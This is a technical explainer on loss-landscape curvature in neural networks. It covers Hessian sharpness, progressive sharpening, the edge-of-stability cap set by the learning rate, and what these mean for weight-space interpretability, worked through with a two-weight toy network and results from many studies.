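# Does the sharpness of a trained network reflect what it learned or how it was trained? Progressive sharpening, the edge of stability and optimizer artifacts in loss curvature

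## What loss curvature is and why interpretability researchers use it

A neural network's loss is a number that measures its error on a set of examples. Training searches for weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, that make the loss small. Loss curvature describes how the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. If the loss is the height of a surface over the space of all possible weights, high curvature corresponds to a narrow ravine and low curvature to a broad valley floor. Optimization researchers study curvature because it limits how large a training step can safely be. Some researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to work out what algorithm a trained network runs, study it because they hope to learn what each part of the network does from the shape of the surface around the finished weights.

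### How training moves the weights

Almost all training relies on the gradient, the list of first derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight. The loss rises fastest in the direction of the gradient, so gradient descent steps the opposite way:

w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here w stands for all the weights, ∇L for the gradient, and η for the learning rate (or step size), a small positive number that the person training the network picks. Full-batch gradient descent computes the gradient over every training example at each step. This is slow on large datasets, so in practice people use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a minibatch, a small random sample of the examples.

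Two common extensions of gradient descent are momentum and Adam. Momentum keeps a running velocity, v ← βv − η∇L(w), and moves the weights by v. The coefficient β, between 0 and 1, controls how much past gradients contribute to the current step. Adam, a standard optimizer for language models, combines momentum with a separate step size for each weight by dividing each weight's step by a running estimate of the typical size of its recent gradients. The training recipe is the choice of optimizer, learning rate and schedule, momentum, batch size and weight decay (a steady pull of the weights toward zero). It does not include the data, the architecture or the loss function.

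### The Hessian and sharpness

Curvature is a matter of second derivatives. A network with n weights has n² of them, one for each pair of weights, and the Hessian H is the n-by-n matrix that holds them. Near any point w, the loss after a small move δ is approximately

L(w + δ) ≈ L(w) + ∇L(w)·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

An eigenvector of H is a direction u that H only stretches, so Hu = λu. The stretch factor λ is the eigenvalue, and it equals the curvature of the loss along u. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so a move of length t along u raises the loss by about ½λt². A move of length 0.1 therefore raises the loss by about 1 if λ is 200, and by about 0.0001 if λ is 0.02. If λ is negative, the loss surface curves downward along u. In trained networks a few eigenvalues are typically much larger than the rest and a large bulk is close to zero, as Matveev, Esser and colleagues note in *Functional Degeneracy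 in Neural Networks* (2026).

Sharpness here means the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the full training loss. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) use the term this way in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, and they do not claim that sharpness is related to generalization, meaning performance on new data.

Other papers define sharpness differently. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) defines it as the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of all the eigenvalues. *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization* (2022) explains that the top eigenvalue measures the worst loss increase from a small change of a given size, while the trace measures the expected increase from a random one. If a Hessian has one eigenvalue of 100 and a million eigenvalues of 0.001, its top eigenvalue is 100 but its trace is 1,100, and most of that trace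 comes from the small eigenvalues.

Other variants adjust for the size of the weights or measure how the loss changes farther from the trained weights. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) uses average-case and worst-case "adaptive" sharpness within a chosen radius. In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) multiply each entry of the Hessian by the absolute values of the two corresponding weights, and also measure how much the loss rises under finite perturbations. The finite versions often accounted for differences in generalization much better than the infinitesimal ones. A finding about one of these quantities therefore does not automatically apply to the top eigenvalue.

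### A network with two weights

The smallest network with interesting curvature has two weights, a and b, and computes f(x) = abx. It has two layers of one neuron each and no nonlinearity. Give it a single training example with input 1 and target c, and measure the error by half its square:

L(a, b) = ½(ab − c)²

The gradient is (b(ab − c), a(ab − c)). Differentiating again gives the Hessian, which has rows (b², 2ab − c) and (2ab − c, a²).

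When a = b = c = 1, the network fits its example exactly, and all four entries of the Hessian equal 1. This matrix sends the vector (1, 1) to (2, 2) and the vector (1, −1) to (0, 0), so its eigenvalues are 2 and 0, and the sharpness is 2.

Along the eigenvector (1, 1), both weights grow together and the product overshoots the target. At a = b = 1.1, the product is 1.21 and the loss is about 0.022. Along the other eigenvector, (1, −1), one weight grows while the other shrinks, and the product hardly changes. At a = 1.1 and b = 0.9, the product is 0.99 and the loss is 0.00005, more than 400 times smaller for a move of the same length. The loss is not exactly zero because the perfect solutions lie on the hyperbola ab = 1, and a straight line soon leaves it. *Product-Stability* (Gan, 2026) analyzes this family of models with a general outer loss and shows that the sharpness at any such minimum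 is the second derivative of the outer loss times the sum of the squared weights. For the squared error used here, that is a² + b².

### The two parts of the Hessian

The weights affect the loss only through the network's output, so the chain rule splits the Hessian into two pieces. Write f for the output on one example and ℓ(f) for the loss on it, with ℓ′ and ℓ″ for the first and second derivatives of ℓ with respect to the output. Then the Hessian for that example is

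ℓ″ ∇f ∇fᵀ + ℓ′ ∇²f

and the full Hessian is the average over examples. The first term is the Gauss–Newton part. The vector ∇f records how strongly the output responds to each weight, and ℓ″, the loss's own curvature, weights that response. The second term is the residual part. It depends on how the response itself bends as the weights move, and its weighting ℓ′ is, for squared error, simply the error that remains. For a network with many outputs ∇f becomes a matrix, the Jacobian, and the split keeps the same form.

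In the two-weight network, ∇f = (b, a) and ℓ″ = 1. The Gauss–Newton part of the Hessian has rows (b², ab) and (ab, a²), and the residual part has rows (0, ab − c) and (ab − c, 0). The residual part is zero at a perfect fit but can dominate far from one. Suppose a = b = ½ and c = 1, so that the output is 0.25 and the error is −0.75. The Hessian then has eigenvalues 0.75, along (1, −1), and −0.25, along (1, 1), while the Gauss–Newton part alone has a top eigenvalue of 0.5, along (1, 1). The sharpness at this point comes entirely from the residual part, because the output does not change to first order along (1, −1).

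Cohen and colleagues report that the Gauss–Newton part of the Hessian tends to dominate in real networks. When they trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs, the top eigenvalue of this part closely matched the sharpness.

Curvature also depends on the factor ℓ″, which is always 1 for squared error. For the logistic loss, common in two-way classification, ℓ″ equals p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct answer. It falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.01 at p = 0.99. Curvature can therefore be low once a classifier becomes confident, even if its outputs remain just as sensitive to the weights.

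The Gauss–Newton part suits researchers who want to study the function rather than its fit to the data. Matveev and colleagues make this connection exact for squared error with a "behavioral loss", which compares a perturbed network's outputs with the original network's and ignores the correct answers. The idea comes from *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024). On the training inputs, the Hessian of the behavioral loss at the original weights equals the Gauss–Newton part of the ordinary Hessian, so this part measures how fast the network's behavior changes as its weights change. But networks that compute the same function can have different Gauss–Newton parts. In the two-weight network, the function depends only on the product ab, while ∇f = (b, a) depends on each weight separately.

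### Measuring the top eigenvalues

The Hessian H of a network with seven billion weights would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, too many to write out. Finding its top eigenvalue requires only Hessian-vector products, the values of Hv for given vectors v. Since H is the derivative of the gradient, Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along v. Software computes Hv by taking the inner product of the gradient with v, which is a single number, and differentiating that number with respect to the weights. This takes roughly two backward passes, according to *Taming Curvature* (Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues, 2026), where a backward pass is the computation that produces one gradient.

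Power iteration uses these products to compute an eigenvalue. *PyHessian* (2019) gives pseudocode in which one starts from a random vector v of length 1, multiplies it by H, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats. Each step multiplies the vector's component along every eigenvector by the corresponding eigenvalue, so the component with the largest eigenvalue in absolute size comes to dominate, and vᵀHv approaches that eigenvalue. In the two-weight network at a = b = 1, starting from (1, 0), a single multiplication gives (1, 1), which is already the top eigenvector. Convergence is slower when the second eigenvalue is close to the first. Lanczos iteration, a refinement that uses all the successive products, can recover many eigenvalues at once.

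The method is hard to use on large models. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* that the solvers can need hundreds of iterations and that the fast attention code in modern language models often lacks second derivatives. Most studies have therefore stayed near ten million weights. Their substitute, critical sharpness, is 2 divided by the smallest learning rate at which the next update would raise the loss. Measuring it takes five or six forward passes, and they applied it to models with up to seven billion weights. Ramasinghe and colleagues still compute the true eigenvalue, but they start each power iteration from the previous training step's eigenvector, which reduces the computation to fewer than five products per step at billion-weight scale.

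These savings apply to the top of the spectrum. Matveev and colleagues needed roughly 150 GPU-hours, including training and other analyses, to compute 12,000 leading eigenvectors for each of five digit classifiers, the largest of which had about 153,000 weights.

### Why look for mechanisms in weight space

Most interpretability work studies activations, the intermediate values a network computes on a given input. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, argue for studying the weights directly. Methods that break activations into simple directions leave significant reconstruction errors and do not appear to find a canonical set of units. Training stores what the network learns in its weights, so it is natural to look for mechanisms as directions in weight space, where each point is one full setting of the weights. In their example, the fact that the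 sky is blue may be spread over many neurons in several layers and still correspond to one direction in weight space. Changing the weights along that direction changes the output on inputs that call for the fact, while deleting the direction has no effect on other inputs. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, add a practical reason. Activation-based methods replace parts of the network with simpler functions of a different form, which makes it hard to turn an explanation into a precise edit of the weights. Bushnaq and colleagues split the weights of a 67-million-parameter language model into small components and used them to edit, by hand, how the model predicts emotions.

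That kind of decomposition does not need the Hessian, but the Hessian can help identify weight changes that have no effect on what the network computes. In the 2024 paper that introduced the behavioral loss, Bushnaq and colleagues observe that many settings of the weights implement the same function. For example, an attention head's output depends on two of its weight matrices only through their product, much as the two-weight network's output depends only on ab. At a minimum of the loss, every direction along which the weights can move without changing the function is an eigenvector of the Hessian with eigenvalue zero. If these directions could be removed, what remained might be easier to interpret.

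The reverse inference, that a direction with low curvature is unimportant, is weaker. A loss of w⁴ has zero curvature at w = 0 and still depends on w. A direction can also look flat on average because only a few examples use it. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) interprets many of the flat directions in language models this way, using K-FAC to approximate each layer's curvature. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) objects more broadly that components learned mainly in weight space have no explicit tie to the features in a network's activations, and that the methods remain hard to scale.

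All these uses of curvature assume that it reflects what the network learned. But Cohen and colleagues found that under full-batch gradient descent, sharpness typically rises to about 2 divided by the learning rate and stays there. The same architecture trained on the same dataset would then reach a sharpness near 200 with a learning rate of 0.01 and near 100 with a learning rate of 0.02. If the learning rate sets the sharpness, it is unclear what we can learn from sharpness about the function the network computes. It is also unclear whether the same doubt applies to the rest of the Hessian, including the directions of its top eigenvectors and its many eigenvalues near zero.

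## Why curvature rises during training

Sharpness tends to rise as a network trains, even when the learning rate is too small to limit it. Cohen and colleagues call this progressive sharpening. Because it occurs without interference from the optimizer, studying it is the best way to learn what the model, the data and the loss contribute to curvature.

### The rise in the two-weight network

If both weights of the two-weight network start at the same small positive value, a = b = s, the two entries of the gradient are equal, so gradient descent keeps the weights equal, and s grows until s² = c. Along this path, the Hessian's diagonal entries are s² and its off-diagonal entries are 2s² − c. Its eigenvalues are 3s² − c, along (1, 1), and c − s², along (1, −1). The sharpness is the larger one.

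With c = 10, the sharpness is about 10 near s = 0 and falls as s grows, reaching 5 when s² = 5 and the output is halfway to its target. Beyond that point, 3s² − c is the larger eigenvalue, and the sharpness rises to 20 at the perfect fit. The learning rate does not appear in this calculation and, as long as it is small enough, only changes how many steps training takes.

The early dip comes from the residual part of the Hessian, which shrinks as the error shrinks. The top eigenvalue of the Gauss–Newton part is a² + b², and it rises the whole way, from near 0 to 20. Under gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, it changes at the rate

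d(a² + b²)/dt = 4ab(c − ab)

This is positive when the output has the right sign but is still too small. The output's sensitivity to each weight equals the size of the other weight, so weights large enough to produce a large output also make the output sensitive to changes in them.

If the target is zero, the rate becomes −4a²b², and this part of the curvature can only fall. In *Second-order regression models exhibit progressive sharpening to the edge of stability*, Agarwala, Pedregosa and Pennington (2022) find that their version of this network, trained by gradient descent with finite steps, also does not sharpen when the target is zero. A nonzero target creates a region where curvature can increase.

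### The rise in real networks

Cohen and colleagues gave the first systematic account, following up a conjecture from earlier work on SGD. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using squared error and full-batch gradient descent. The learning rate was 2/600, so the stability threshold was 600. Above this sharpness, gradient descent would diverge on a quadratic loss. The sharpness stayed below the threshold, dipping briefly at the start and then rising continually until the network classified 99% of its training images correctly. The dip resembles the one in the two-weight network, though it may have a different cause.

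They also compared runs at different learning rates by plotting sharpness against training time, the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The curves coincided until each run reached its own threshold, because gradient descent was following the gradient flow path and a smaller learning rate only slowed it down. Many of their other networks behaved the same way. A deep linear network and a Transformer did not stay close to the gradient flow path, but their sharpness also rose.

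The rise can be very large on bigger problems. Cohen and colleagues trained a VGG-19, a standard image classifier, on all of CIFAR-10 with a numerical integrator that approximates gradient flow. The sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2227.6, a factor of about 350. To stay below the threshold throughout, gradient descent would need a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With a learning rate of 0.16, the same network finished training in 329 steps. At practical learning rates, the threshold therefore stops the rise well before sharpness reaches the peak it would reach under gradient flow.

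The size of the rise depends on the network and the task. In gradient flow runs on CIFAR-10, Cohen and colleagues found that sharpness rose more when networks were deeper (they tried one to four hidden layers), when they were narrower (32 to 1,024 neurons per layer) and when training sets were larger. The effect of width is consistent with a theoretical limit in which the Hessian of an infinitely wide network barely changes during training. However, the width runs used cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for classification, and Yoo, Song and Yun (2025) report in *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* that the trend may not hold for squared error. Sharpness does not always rise. In one network that combined squared error with batch normalization, which rescales activations using statistics of the batch, sharpness fell steeply at the start and never returned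 to its initial value.

### The late fall under cross-entropy

With cross-entropy, sharpness usually drops near the end of training because the factor ℓ″ = p(1 − p) shrinks. Cohen and colleagues traced this in a network trained to distinguish airplanes from automobiles. Once the network classifies most examples correctly, gradient descent can keep lowering the loss by scaling up the final layer, which increases the margins, the amounts by which the outputs favor the correct answers. As the margins grew, p(1 − p) shrank, and so did the sharpness. When they removed the factor ℓ″ and kept only the outputs' sensitivity to the weights, the top eigenvalue kept rising until the end of training.

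A network can reach this low sharpness without learning a simple or robust function. In *On progressive sharpening, flat minima and generalisation*, MacDonald, Valmadre and Lucey (2023) trained a ResNet18 image classifier with cross-entropy and no weight decay. It ended with near-zero loss and almost no sharpness, but its outputs were relatively sensitive to changes in the input, and the gap between its training and test loss was relatively large.

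### Ten optimizers on one curve

If progressive sharpening comes from the problem and not the optimizer, different optimizers should produce the same rise. Lee and Lee (2026) tested this in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* by training a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10. For each architecture, every run began from the same initial weights, used batches of 4,096 images and lasted 200,000 steps. Learning rates ranged from 10⁻⁷ to the order of 1.

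The ten optimizers were plain SGD and nine variants that differ in how they combine past gradients. The variants included ordinary and Nesterov momentum, each at two strengths, and some less common filters. Comparing them at equal learning rates would be misleading, because momentum reuses each gradient over many steps. With β = 0.9, a gradient contributes 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10 times its own size, to the total movement of the weights. Lee and Lee therefore multiplied each optimizer's learning rate by the corresponding factor to get an effective learning rate. A run with β = 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.001 has the same effective rate as plain SGD at 0.01.

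After this correction, the curves of final sharpness against effective learning rate nearly coincided for all ten optimizers at low and middle rates. They came apart only near the edge of stability, where sharpness hovers around the optimizer's threshold. Lee and Lee divide the range into three regimes, with these boundaries for the fully connected network:

| Effective learning rate | Final sharpness | Effect of the optimizer |
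|---|---|---|
| Below 0.00005 | Falls as the rate increases; the loss barely improves | Almost none beyond the total gain |
| From 0.00005 to the edge | Rises as the rate increases; the loss drops much further | Small, growing near the edge |
| At the edge and beyond | Inversely proportional to the rate | Sets the constant of proportionality |

The edge of stability began at an effective rate of 0.003 for plain SGD and 0.05 for ordinary momentum with β = 0.9. Across all ten optimizers, this rate ranged from 0.0007 to 0.05.

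The learning rate still matters on the shared part of the curve. Every run had the same number of steps, so runs with lower rates covered less training time. A run of 200,000 steps covers a training time of 10 at an effective rate of 0.00005 and 600 at 0.003. The low regime is therefore mostly the start of training, including the early dip, and the middle regime shows runs that got further. Lee and Lee's plots of whole runs support this reading, since the low-rate runs overlap almost perfectly when plotted against training time. Two checkpoints saved after the same number of steps can therefore differ in sharpness even if neither run came near its threshold.

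A learning rate high enough to put the edge of stability below the sharpness at initialization also prevents the rise, because sharpness then has to fall. Lee and Lee describe the shared curve as a "material property" of the problem that appears only when the optimizer and learning rate allow sharpness to rise.

The curve had a different shape for each architecture, which is good evidence that architecture matters. But the study used only one dataset, so it cannot separate the model's effect from the data's. It also left out adaptive optimizers such as Adam, so its results may not carry over to language models. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, a 2026 study of finetuning, notes that there is no definitive proof that language models sharpen in the same way, since they are trained with adaptive optimizers and small batches and usually see each training example once.

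### Why fitting the data raises sharpness

Sharpness rises whenever a step that lowers the loss also moves the weights toward higher sharpness. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) writes this condition as −∇L·∇S > 0, where S is the sharpness. But the condition nearly restates the phenomenon, so an explanation has to show why it holds so often.

MacDonald and colleagues look for the reason in the function that the network has to learn. Their central quantity is the input-output Jacobian, which measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in the input. If two similar images have very different labels, a network that fits both must change its output quickly somewhere between them. They prove, with high probability over the choice of training data, that the largest Jacobian norm on the training set is at least

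(distance between two targets − 2e) / (distance between the two inputs) − V

for every pair of training examples. Here e limits the error that remains on each example, and V measures how much the Jacobian varies close to the training points. As e shrinks during training, the bound grows, although a large V can make it useless.

The theorem is about sensitivity to inputs, but sharpness measures sensitivity to weights, so MacDonald and colleagues connect the two with an assumption they concede is "not mathematically rigorous". They argue that the Gauss–Newton part contains the Jacobians of all layers after the first, so it should usually grow with them. The link can be checked directly in the two-weight network, where the input-output Jacobian is ab and the sharpness at a perfect fit is a² + b², which is never less than 2|ab|. A steeper function therefore has a higher minimum sharpness, but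 the actual sharpness can be above that minimum.

They tested the idea with label smoothing, which makes each target slightly less than fully certain and so brings the targets of different classes closer together. In a VGG11 trained on CIFAR-10, more smoothing led to less growth in the Jacobian and less sharpening. Moving the inputs closer together, which should steepen the function, did not reliably increase sharpness, because the outputs also became less sensitive to the weights. The function therefore influences sharpness, but other factors can cancel its effect.

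A simpler indicator is the size of the last layer. The network's output is the last layer's weights multiplied by the features from earlier layers, so larger final weights make the output more sensitive to changes in those layers. In *Analyzing Sharpness along GD Trajectory*, Li, Wang and Li (2022) found that the norm of the last layer and the sharpness moved in the same direction most of the time, in networks ranging from two-layer linear ones to a ResNet18. Under gradient flow with squared error, this norm grows when the predictions, taken together, point toward the labels but fall short of them. In the two-weight network, this is the same condition as before, 0 < ab < c. Li and colleagues also prove that progressive sharpening occurs in two-layer linear networks, under several assumptions about how training proceeds.

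### How much sharpness the data require

These accounts explain the direction of the rise but not its size. Yoo and colleagues can predict the size for a deep linear network with one neuron per layer, which is the two-weight network with more layers and many inputs. They define the difficulty of a dataset as

Q = Σ dᵢ² / σᵢ²

where σᵢ is the strength of the i-th independent pattern in the inputs and dᵢ is how much of the labels lies along that pattern. Q is large when the labels depend on patterns that are faint in the inputs, because fitting them requires large weights. It equals the squared length of the smallest weight vector with which a plain linear model fits the data.

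For a network of depth D whose layers have equal norms, they prove upper and lower bounds on the sharpness at a perfect fit. On real data one term dominates both bounds:

predicted sharpness = (σ₁² / N) · Q^((D−1)/D)

Here N is the number of examples and σ₁ is the strength of the strongest pattern. Larger datasets tend to be harder to fit. For telling cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, Q averaged 0.22 with 100 images, 1.70 with 300 and 44.44 with 1,000. At depth 2, the predicted sharpness rose from 365 with 100 images to 5,243 with 1,000.

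Extra depth raises the predicted sharpness only if Q is above 1. The running example shows a similar pattern. If D equal weights must multiply to 10, the sharpness at the fit is 20 for two weights, about 65 for three and about 126 for four. If they must multiply to 0.1, the sharpness falls from 0.2 for two weights to about 0.14 for three and about 0.13 for four.

Yoo and colleagues then tested the formula on networks their proof does not cover, training each one on 50 random subsets of data. The correlation between predicted and measured sharpness was 0.99 for a five-layer linear network with 2,048 neurons per layer and 0.81 for a four-layer tanh network trained on photographs of house numbers. The absolute values did not match exactly, but a quantity computed from the data alone, before training, predicted much of the variation in final sharpness when no threshold interfered. This quantity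 measures how hard the labels are to fit, which is much less specific than how the network fits them.

The final sharpness also depends on the starting weights. In the two-weight network, gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant, and the final sharpness is √((a² − b²)² + 4c²). With c = 10, a balanced start leads to a sharpness of 20, while a start at a = √15 and b = 0 leads to 25, though both runs learn the same function. Yoo and colleagues prove the corresponding result for their two-layer model. So even with the optimizer's effects removed, sharpness does not depend on the learned function alone.

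### Sharpening along an irrelevant direction

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Example of Edge-of-Stability and Progressive Sharpening*, prove that sharpness can rise because of an input that has nothing to do with the answer. Their network has two inputs. One is large and irrelevant, and the other is small and equals the target. A first-layer weight multiplies each input (β₁ for the irrelevant one, β₂ for the relevant one), and a shared second-layer weight α multiplies the sum. The loss is

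½λ₁(αβ₁)² + ½λ₂(αβ₂ − 1)²

where λ₁ and λ₂ are the variances of the two inputs, with λ₁ at least 100 and λ₂ at most 1/λ₁.

To fit the target, αβ₂ has to reach 1, and α grows in the process. Because α also multiplies the large irrelevant input, the output becomes more sensitive to β₁. Liu and colleagues show that the sharpness stays between λ₁α² and 1.12λ₁α², and that the top eigenvector points almost entirely along β₁. Learning the relevant input therefore makes the network sharper, mainly along the weight on the irrelevant input. They chose this setup because earlier experiments had linked the sharpest directions in image classifiers to large features, such as background color, that do little to predict the label.

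The proof holds only under restrictive conditions: the initial weights must lie in a set where the pull toward fitting the target outweighs the pull toward shrinking α, the learning rate must be large, and the algorithm must clip β₁ to a fixed range. The sharpness also starts at more than half the stability threshold, so the proof covers less than a twofold rise before the edge of stability, much less than the 350-fold rise in the VGG-19.

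### Sharpening without a neural network

Curvature may rise even in models without layers. If a model's output is linear in the weights, as in ordinary linear regression, its sensitivity to the weights never changes, and neither does the curvature under squared error. Agarwala and colleagues study models whose output is a quadratic function of the weights, because a quadratic term is the simplest addition that allows the sensitivity to change.

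The coefficients of this model are random, with no network structure, and the analysis covers the start of gradient flow for very large models and datasets. On average, the top eigenvalue of the Gauss–Newton part has zero slope and a positive second derivative at initialization, so it starts level and then rises. It rises faster when the initial errors are larger. The theorem covers only the first moments of training, but it shows that a random quadratic model can sharpen too, so sharpening alone is weak evidence about what a network has learned.

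Some results point to different causes. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) proves progressive sharpening for a tiny classifier with logistic loss, under specific learning rates and initial weights. The rise comes from the loss function, because the margins start far from zero, where p(1 − p) is tiny, and move toward zero, where it is largest. The reverse movement causes the late drop in curvature under cross-entropy. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* solves deep linear networks trained by SGD at small learning rates and attributes sharpness to an imbalance in the label noise. That result concerns the Hessian's trace, so it does not directly explain the rise of the top eigenvalue.

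The strongest proofs thus cover linear networks, random quadratic models and very small classifiers. For realistic nonlinear networks, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists a quantitative explanation of progressive sharpening as an open problem. Experiments show that the rise in sharpness is common and, below the edge of stability, largely independent of how the optimizer uses past gradients, but no proof yet establishes how large the rise is in a network like the VGG-19.

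## How the learning rate caps the largest curvature

Under gradient flow, the sharpness of the VGG-19 climbed past 2,000. At a practical learning rate, the climb stops far earlier because gradient descent becomes unstable when the sharpness is too high for the step size. For a quadratic loss, one line of algebra gives the threshold.

### Where the threshold comes from

Suppose the loss depends on a single weight, L(w) = ½λw², so that its curvature is λ everywhere and its minimum lies at w = 0. The gradient is λw, and one step of gradient descent gives

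w ← w − ηλw = (1 − ηλ)w

Each step multiplies the weight's distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ. If ηλ is below 1, the weight approaches the minimum from one side. If ηλ is between 1 and 2, the weight jumps across the minimum at every step but lands closer each time. If ηλ is above 2, the distance grows without limit. The stability threshold is therefore λ = 2/η.

If λ = 20, a learning rate of 0.09 gives a factor of 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, so an error of 1 becomes −0.8, then 0.64, and shrinks to about 0.01 after 20 steps. With a learning rate of 0.11, the factor is −1.2, and the same error grows to about 38 after 20 steps.

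On a quadratic with many weights, this calculation applies separately to each eigenvector of the Hessian. Cohen and colleagues illustrate it with eigenvalues of 20 and 1. At a learning rate of 0.11, gradient descent converges along the flatter direction, where the factor is 0.89, but diverges along the sharper one. Gradient descent diverges if any eigenvalue exceeds 2/η, so the largest eigenvalue determines whether it is stable.

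When the loss is not quadratic, gradient descent can be unstable at every perfect fit without diverging, as the two-weight network with a target of 10 shows. Its flattest perfect fit, a = b = √10, has a sharpness of 20. At a learning rate of 0.09 the threshold is 22.2, and gradient descent can settle at this fit. At 0.11 the threshold is 18.2, so every perfect fit is unstable. From a small balanced start, the weights end up alternating between two points indefinitely, with the output switching between about 6.6 and 12.5. In *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, Litman (2026) proves that in two-layer linear networks the size of this alternation grows continuously from zero once the learning rate passes 1/σ₁, where σ₁ is the largest singular value of the target. In the two-weight network σ₁ is the target, 10, so the critical learning rate is 0.1.

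### What happens in full-batch training

Larger networks usually have many ways to fit their data, some flatter than others, so the threshold doesn't necessarily prevent a fit. At a learning rate of 0.01, the threshold is 200. When Cohen and colleagues used this rate to train the network with two hidden layers from their progressive sharpening experiment, sharpness rose to 200. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the top eigenvector, a little farther each time, as the quadratic calculation predicts. For about 215 steps these swings were too small to affect the loss much, and then the loss spiked.

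The loss came back down and kept falling unevenly, whereas on a true quadratic the run would have diverged. Sharpness hovered around 200 for the rest of training. In runs at other learning rates, it leveled off at the corresponding 2/η. It stayed very slightly above the threshold with squared error and by a small but visible amount with cross-entropy.

The pattern held in eleven fully connected and convolutional architectures, a Transformer trained on Wikipedia text, deep linear networks and three standard image classifiers trained on all of CIFAR-10. The next few eigenvalues after the largest also rose until they leveled off near 2/η, so the learning rate can set several of the largest curvatures.

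Whether a run reaches the threshold depends on how high its sharpness would rise without the cap. For the VGG-19, any learning rate between about 0.0009 and 0.32 puts the threshold between the initial sharpness and the peak under gradient flow. At 0.16, the threshold is 12.5, less than a hundredth of that peak. Where progressive sharpening is weak, a run at a moderate learning rate may never reach the edge of stability, in which case the cap does not affect its final sharpness.

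Cohen and colleagues list other exceptions besides the late fall under cross-entropy. In some networks with ReLU activations, which have a kink at zero, the sharpness leveled off slightly below the threshold. In some networks with batch normalization, trained at very small learning rates, the sharpness at the weights leveled off below 2/η, while the sharpness between the weights of consecutive steps was just above it.

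### Why training does not diverge

The quadratic approximation treats curvature as constant, so it cannot explain why sharpness stops rising. In *Self-Stabilization*, Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022) explain this using the cubic term of the Taylor expansion.

Suppose the weights have swung a distance δ away from a central point w̄ along the top eigenvector u. Write S for the sharpness at w̄ and ∇S for its gradient, the direction in weight space along which sharpness rises fastest. The gradient of the loss at the displaced point is then approximately

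∇L(w̄ + δu) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + δSu + ½δ²∇S

The first term is the ordinary gradient, which lowers the loss. The second causes the swings, and it changes sign whenever δ does. The third depends on δ², so it keeps the same sign on both sides of the swing. Since gradient descent steps against the gradient, the third term moves the weights toward lower sharpness at every step. This effect is negligible while the swings are small and becomes strong as they grow.

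Two numbers are enough to follow the process: δ and the excess sharpness y = S − 2/η. Let α = −∇L·∇S, which measures how fast ordinary training raises sharpness, and let β be the squared length of ∇S. In a simplified version of the theory, each step changes the two numbers as follows:

δ ← −(1 + ηy)δ

y ← y + η(α − ½βδ²)

These equations produce a cycle with four stages:

1. While δ is small, ordinary training dominates and sharpness rises by ηα per step.
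2. Once sharpness passes 2/η, y is positive and the swings grow. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a sharpness of 205, each swing is 5% larger than the last, and the swings grow tenfold in about 47 steps.
3. When |δ| exceeds √(2α/β), the downward push outweighs progressive sharpening, and sharpness falls.
4. Sharpness drops below 2/η and the swings shrink. At a sharpness of 195, each is 5% smaller than the last. Once they are small, sharpness rises again.

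The loss is higher than at the central point by about δ²/η, so it spikes when the swings are largest and drops as they fade. In the simplified equations, the cycle repeats forever at the same size, but in the networks that Damian and colleagues trained, it settled after a few rounds into a steady swing of size √(2α/β), with sharpness close to the threshold.

In the two-weight network, the stabilizing effect is exact. A step of gradient descent multiplies the imbalance a² − b² by

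1 − η²(ab − c)²

Gradient flow would leave the imbalance unchanged, but finite steps shrink it whenever the output is too high or too low, as long as the error is not too large. A smaller imbalance means a flatter fit. For example, with a target of 10 and a learning rate of 0.09, training that starts at a = 4.5 and b = 2.2 begins close to a perfect fit whose sharpness is about 25. This is above the threshold of 22.2, so the weights cannot settle there. The loss climbs from 0.005 to about 5.7 over 18 steps and then falls back toward zero. Meanwhile, the imbalance drops from 15.4 to 7.1, and the final sharpness is about 21.2. The network now computes f(x) = 10x, the same function it would have computed at the sharper fit.

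This run has only one burst because nothing pushes sharpness up again once the network fits its example. In a larger network that is still learning, progressive sharpening keeps bringing sharpness back to the threshold. The cap therefore depends on both this upward force and the downward one, and Damian and colleagues assume progressive sharpening without explaining it.

Their theorem also allows only one eigenvalue to reach the threshold and covers a limited number of steps. It assumes a bound on how quickly the third derivatives change. That assumption failed in some experiments, especially with logistic loss, so they generalized the equations to cover those cases. Within these limits, the predictions matched the loss and sharpness of a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a small Transformer. When several eigenvalues reached the threshold together, the motion looked much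 more chaotic.

### The cap as a constraint on training

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, avoid that difficulty by averaging over the swings. In the average, the term δSu cancels, because the swings to either side are equally large. The term ½δ²∇S does not cancel. If σ² is the average of δ², the smoothed path of the weights follows

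dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

Here one unit of time t corresponds to one training step. The remaining unknown is σ², and the observation that sharpness stays at 2/η determines it. Along this path sharpness changes at the rate η(α − ½σ²β), which is zero only if

σ² = 2α/β

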